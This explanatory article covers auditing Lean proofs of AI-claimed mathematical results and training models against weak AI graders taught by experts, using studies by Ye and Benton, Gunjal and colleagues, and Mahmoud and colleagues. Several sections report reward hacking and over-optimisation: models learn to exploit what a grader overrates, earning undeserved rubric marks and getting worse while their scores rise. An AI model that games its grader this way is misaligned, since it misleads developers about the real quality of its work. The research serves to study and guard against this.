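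This makes it possible to run a benchmark without known answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, an AI system has to prove or disprove it in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, credited to an internal Claude model. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles and can have infinitely many dimensions. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on such a space (a well-behaved way of moving its points) must map some closed subspace, other than the zero point or the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator on the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space that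 has no such subspace. Anthropic published the proof as an ordinary paper and in Lean.

In *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself independently rebuilt the Lean proof from Anthropic's files and ran it through three separate checkers, which guards against a bug in any one of them. The auditors also confirmed that the proof used only standard axioms and contained no "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing proof. These checks did not require anyone to follow the construction or have another counterexample to compare it with.

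The auditors also had to check that the Lean file contained the right theorem. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class in which there may be no angles. If the file had described a Banach space, the kernel would have accepted a true theorem that didn't solve the open problem. The auditors expanded every definition in the formal statement until they could confirm that it was about Hilbert spaces.

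The word "closed" matters just as much, because without it the answer to the problem would be an easy yes. If you start with any non-zero point, apply the operator repeatedly, and take all finite combinations of that point and the results, you get a subspace that the operator maps into itself. In an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, this subspace never fills the whole space.

The same thing can happen with the theorem about odd numbers. If someone typed 12 instead of 24, the kernel would accept a corrected ending to the flawed copy, because a multiple of 4 and 6 is always a multiple of 12. The proof would be valid, but the theorem would be weaker than intended. Anyone can spot that error. Seeing that a definition describes the wrong kind of space takes some training, but reading the statement is still far less work than refereeing the proof.

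Checking becomes a large job when there are hundreds of statements. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Mathematicians had to referee the other 58% from scratch, without a complete formal proof or an earlier expert solution.

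## Training a model against a weak grader taught by an expert

When a grader's verdict is used as a reward in training, wrongly passing one flawed proof makes the AI model that wrote it more likely to write others like it. Training can take 100,000 attempts or more, and after each batch it adjusts the model towards whatever the grader scored highly. Experts can't read that many, so developers use a weaker grader, usually another AI model, and an expert can give it only a limited number of examples.

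### How a grader's mistakes affect the model

In a common training method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same task and the grader scores them all. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

(answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Only the differences between scores within the group affect training, so a grader that gives every answer ten points too many does no harm. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing, which happens often when the grader can only pass or fail. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten. If it makes eight attempts, all eight will fail 43% of the time, so a useful grader has to tell bad answers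 from slightly less bad ones.

A model can still learn well from a grader that makes many random mistakes. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of grader errors in 2026, explain that random errors shrink the learning signal by the factor *c* − *m*, just as a judge's errors shrink the measured gap between two AI systems. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions, which gave the grader a balanced accuracy of 0.6. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a maths test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. A different model collapsed when researchers reversed 30% of the rewards.

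A grader's mistakes are more dangerous when the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a grader overrates any story that ends with a funeral, and one story in a hundred does. Someone who used this grader to judge a single batch of stories would hardly notice. In training, the funeral stories score higher than the others in their groups, so the model writes more of them, until nearly every story ends that way and the grader overrates nearly all of them. Gupta and Joshi also report that graders have rewarded worthless answers even when given correct reference answers.

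### Stories and research plans

Ye and Benton tested how useful an expert's verdicts on a small share of the work could be. In one setting, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. A stronger model played the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a critique of each piece and then scored it from 0 to 100. In each setting, the weak grader was the same model as the writer.

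When the expert graded everything, the model's scores rose by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. Ye and Benton treat these gains as the most that training could achieve. The table shows what share of them the model achieved when trained with each kind of weak grader.

| How the weak grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric based on ten verdicts | up to 35% | about 35% |
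| Five graded examples in the prompt | little | little |
| Graded examples for each task | about 35% | no improvement |
| Fine-tuning on full written verdicts | about 80% to 100% | 100% |

To write a rubric, Opus read ten pieces of work alongside its own verdicts and the weak grader's, looking for what the weak grader had missed. For the stories, Ye and Benton had Opus write 20 rubrics and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on another 800 stories. The whole run used about 3,000 expert verdicts, about a fiftieth of the number needed to grade everything. Most of them were used to choose rubrics and check progress rather than to teach the grader.

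For the research plans, using the rubrics worked no better than using the weak grader without them. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. The rubrics may have given Haiku little new information.

Five graded examples in the prompt helped little in either setting. Marked scripts can teach exam markers a lot, but here the model writing the stories kept adjusting to its grader, and it exploited graders with examples faster than graders with rubrics. Giving the grader examples from the same task helped with the stories but required about 5,000 verdicts, because each story topic needed its own examples.

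Fine-tuning changes the grader itself, whereas a rubric changes only its instructions. One story grader, trained on 20,000 expert verdicts at the start and 10,000 more at each update, closed the whole gap with a third of the verdicts that full expert grading would need. Another, trained on 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update, closed about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer verdicts than full expert grading. For the plans, these smaller amounts were enough to close the whole gap, with 10 times fewer verdicts than full expert grading. But fine-tuning the story grader on only a few verdicts initially made it agree with the expert less.

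### Over-optimisation

Ye and Benton had the expert score samples of the work throughout training. When the untaught grader gave the rewards, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps of 64 stories or 128 plans each. This is over-optimisation, or training past the point where a higher score from the grader still means better work. The step at which the decline began varied a lot from run to run. Once the work had got worse, it was hard to improve again, so in the rubric experiments the researchers paused training every 50 steps to collect 100 expert verdicts.

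Writing a new rubric after the expert's scores fell brought little further improvement, and the weak grader was soon giving the stories nearly full marks again. One likely reason is that training removes only the faults the weak grader can detect. Describing the remaining faults better in the rubric doesn't help much if the grader can't recognise them in a story.

Graders that agreed more closely with the expert before training usually gave better results, but the expert's scores sometimes fell even while they were positively correlated with the weak grader's. Ye and Benton's method for predicting the expert's scores from the training rewards nearly always predicted an improvement, even when the scores were falling. They suspect that sudden failures are part of the reason. In one run, the stories became extremely long and switched languages around step 700, and the expert's scores dropped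 sharply.

Fine-tuned graders held up longer, partly because they kept receiving verdicts on the model's latest work. Ye and Benton showed this by restarting the story training from the original model. A grader that had seen verdicts only on the original model's stories couldn't recover the whole gap, but graders that had also learned from later stories could. An expert's examples go out of date as the model's writing changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which retraining graders on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation but helped less each time.

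### Reasons and scores

Ye and Benton also fine-tuned a story grader on the expert's scores alone, using the same number of verdicts as for the grader that recovered the whole gap. Over-optimisation began within 200 steps of every update. They trained another grader on the critiques alone, and it recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as a grader trained on the same number of complete verdicts.

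A critique contains information that a score lacks. Given only a score of 62, a grader might attribute it to the story's length, vocabulary or subject. Given a critique of the story's clichéd ending, the grader can look for the same fault in other stories. The scores were also noisy. When Opus 4.1 graded a single story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points.

The grader that learned from scores had to give a score immediately, while the others wrote an assessment first. Some of the others' advantage may therefore come from reasoning before scoring, regardless of what the expert wrote.

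### A model in the expert's place

No human expert graded anything in these experiments. A recovery of 100% means that Opus 4.5 rated the plans as highly as it would have if it had done all the grading itself, and Opus 4.5 may be a poor stand-in for a researcher. When Baig and colleagues had models judge safety research proposals, Opus 4.5's score was within the margin of error of guessing. Grading an experiment plan is a different task, but it requires much the same judgment. Haiku and Opus also come from the same developer, so Haiku can presumably learn to grade like Opus more easily than like a person.

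The ceiling is also uncertain. Even with the expert as grader, the model's work eventually became repetitive, and Ye and Benton decided by hand where to stop and treat the result as the ceiling. They tried only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

The workload would also be heavy for human experts. The smallest successful fine-tuning run for research plans began with 3,000 written verdicts. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study averaged ten minutes per proposal, and at that pace 3,000 verdicts would take 500 hours.

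Bansal and colleagues, at the investment company Vanguard, needed far fewer. Human experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. An AI judge then applied the rubric while a small model trained on a set of 79,000 questions. On two measures of how well it found the right passages, the model scored up to 6% and 6.7% higher than one trained on simpler, mostly pass-or-fail rewards. It is hard to say how much the experts contributed, because half the method was an automatic check on whether the search had found a known answer, and almost any finer-grained score would have broken the ties that make pass-or-fail rewards uninformative.

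### A reference for every task

A grader that has a reference for every training task doesn't have to generalize from a few examples. Shi and colleagues had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, write references for 60,000 requests, which cost about $40. Two smaller models first learned to imitate the references. Each then wrote five answers to every request, and a copy of the same model compared them in pairs. The researchers then trained each model to prefer its best answer to its worst. Some judges used the RefEval prompt, which had already made weak judges more accurate, and others worked without references.

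The table shows scores on two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then trained by a judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
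| Or by a judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Imitation produced the largest gains, 15 to 34 points. A judge without references added 12 to 16 points, and giving it references added another 2 to 6. References improved both models substantially on coding and maths but helped Qwen less with creative requests, where good answers vary most. When a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the references, giving them to Llama's judge added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, a difference that is hard to explain.

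Shi and colleagues' method gave the writer little opportunity to exploit the judge, because the writer produced all its answers before this stage of training and the judge compared them once. The $40 cost also depended on having a stronger model to copy. If only human experts could write the references, almost no one could afford 60,000 of them.

### Turning an expert's answer into a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI model turn each reference answer into a rubric for that task. In one example, the task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents, but the patient should get only about 150 at first because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric gives separate credit for the formula, the cautious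 dose and the reason for caution, so the grader doesn't have to work out which parts of the reference matter.

The researchers trained a small model on 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader with no help | 23.9% |
| Grader with the reference answer | 31.7% |
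| Grader with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Grader with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Grader with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics based on reference answers beat rubrics written without them by about four points and did as well as the human-written rubrics. They also beat giving the grader the reference answer itself. However, a better rubric writer could make up some of the four-point difference without seeing the references. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the main rubrics, and when GPT-4o wrote rubrics without the references, the model scored 34.2%.

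GPT-4o-mini was the grader during training, and it also marked the tests in Gunjal and colleagues' main comparison. A model that had learned what GPT-4o-mini tends to overrate would get undeserved marks both in training and on the tests.

### What a rubric leaves out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for such undeserved marks in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training models against GPT-4o-mini and against a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, and having three leading models check the marks. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, all three checkers rejected 39% of the newly earned marks early in training and 65% later. On HealthBench, the model's score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the checkers rejected only 15% to 21% of new marks and the score kept rising. Both graders made the same kinds of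 mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A strong grader can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. When the three checkers compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the model trained against the stronger grader to the untrained model on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also much longer, less relevant and less accurate.

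The rubrics in this experiment came from a collection that AI models had generated from reference responses, and about 90% of the marks rewarded an answer for containing something. A rubric based on a good answer will mostly omit the many ways of being wrong or long-winded, because a good answer only shows what to include. The judges that preferred the shorter answers were also AI models, but their criticism about accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

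Over-optimisation also seems to be worst on unfamiliar tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) took a model trained on one set of medical questions and tested it on a different, harder set. The model's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score for the same work rose to 72%. In science, the true score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Rubrics from published papers

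Experts have already published much work that could serve as exemplars. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used an AI model to extract a research goal and a ten-item rubric from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. They then trained another model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans for reaching these goals. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans using the rubrics, which the model being trained never saw. In a test with a smaller model, giving the grader a reference solution as well as the rubric raised the share of rubric items that the plans satisfied only from 20.0% to 21.7%, so the rubric had probably captured most of what the solution could add.

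Twenty-five human experts compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of comparisons, although its average score rose only from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The training also carried over between fields, since a model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, according to AI judges.

The experts preferred the trained model's plans on feasibility only 36% of the time. The weak grader did not detect this problem. The marks it gave for cost and effort kept improving during training, while those from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, got worse. The two graders' overall scores began to diverge at about step 120, so Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

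They could do this because they had a stronger grader than the one used in training. They point out that a developer training a leading model would have no stronger model to use and would need human experts for these checks. In their study, human experts compared two models on 100 goals only once, after training, and this took 225 hours.
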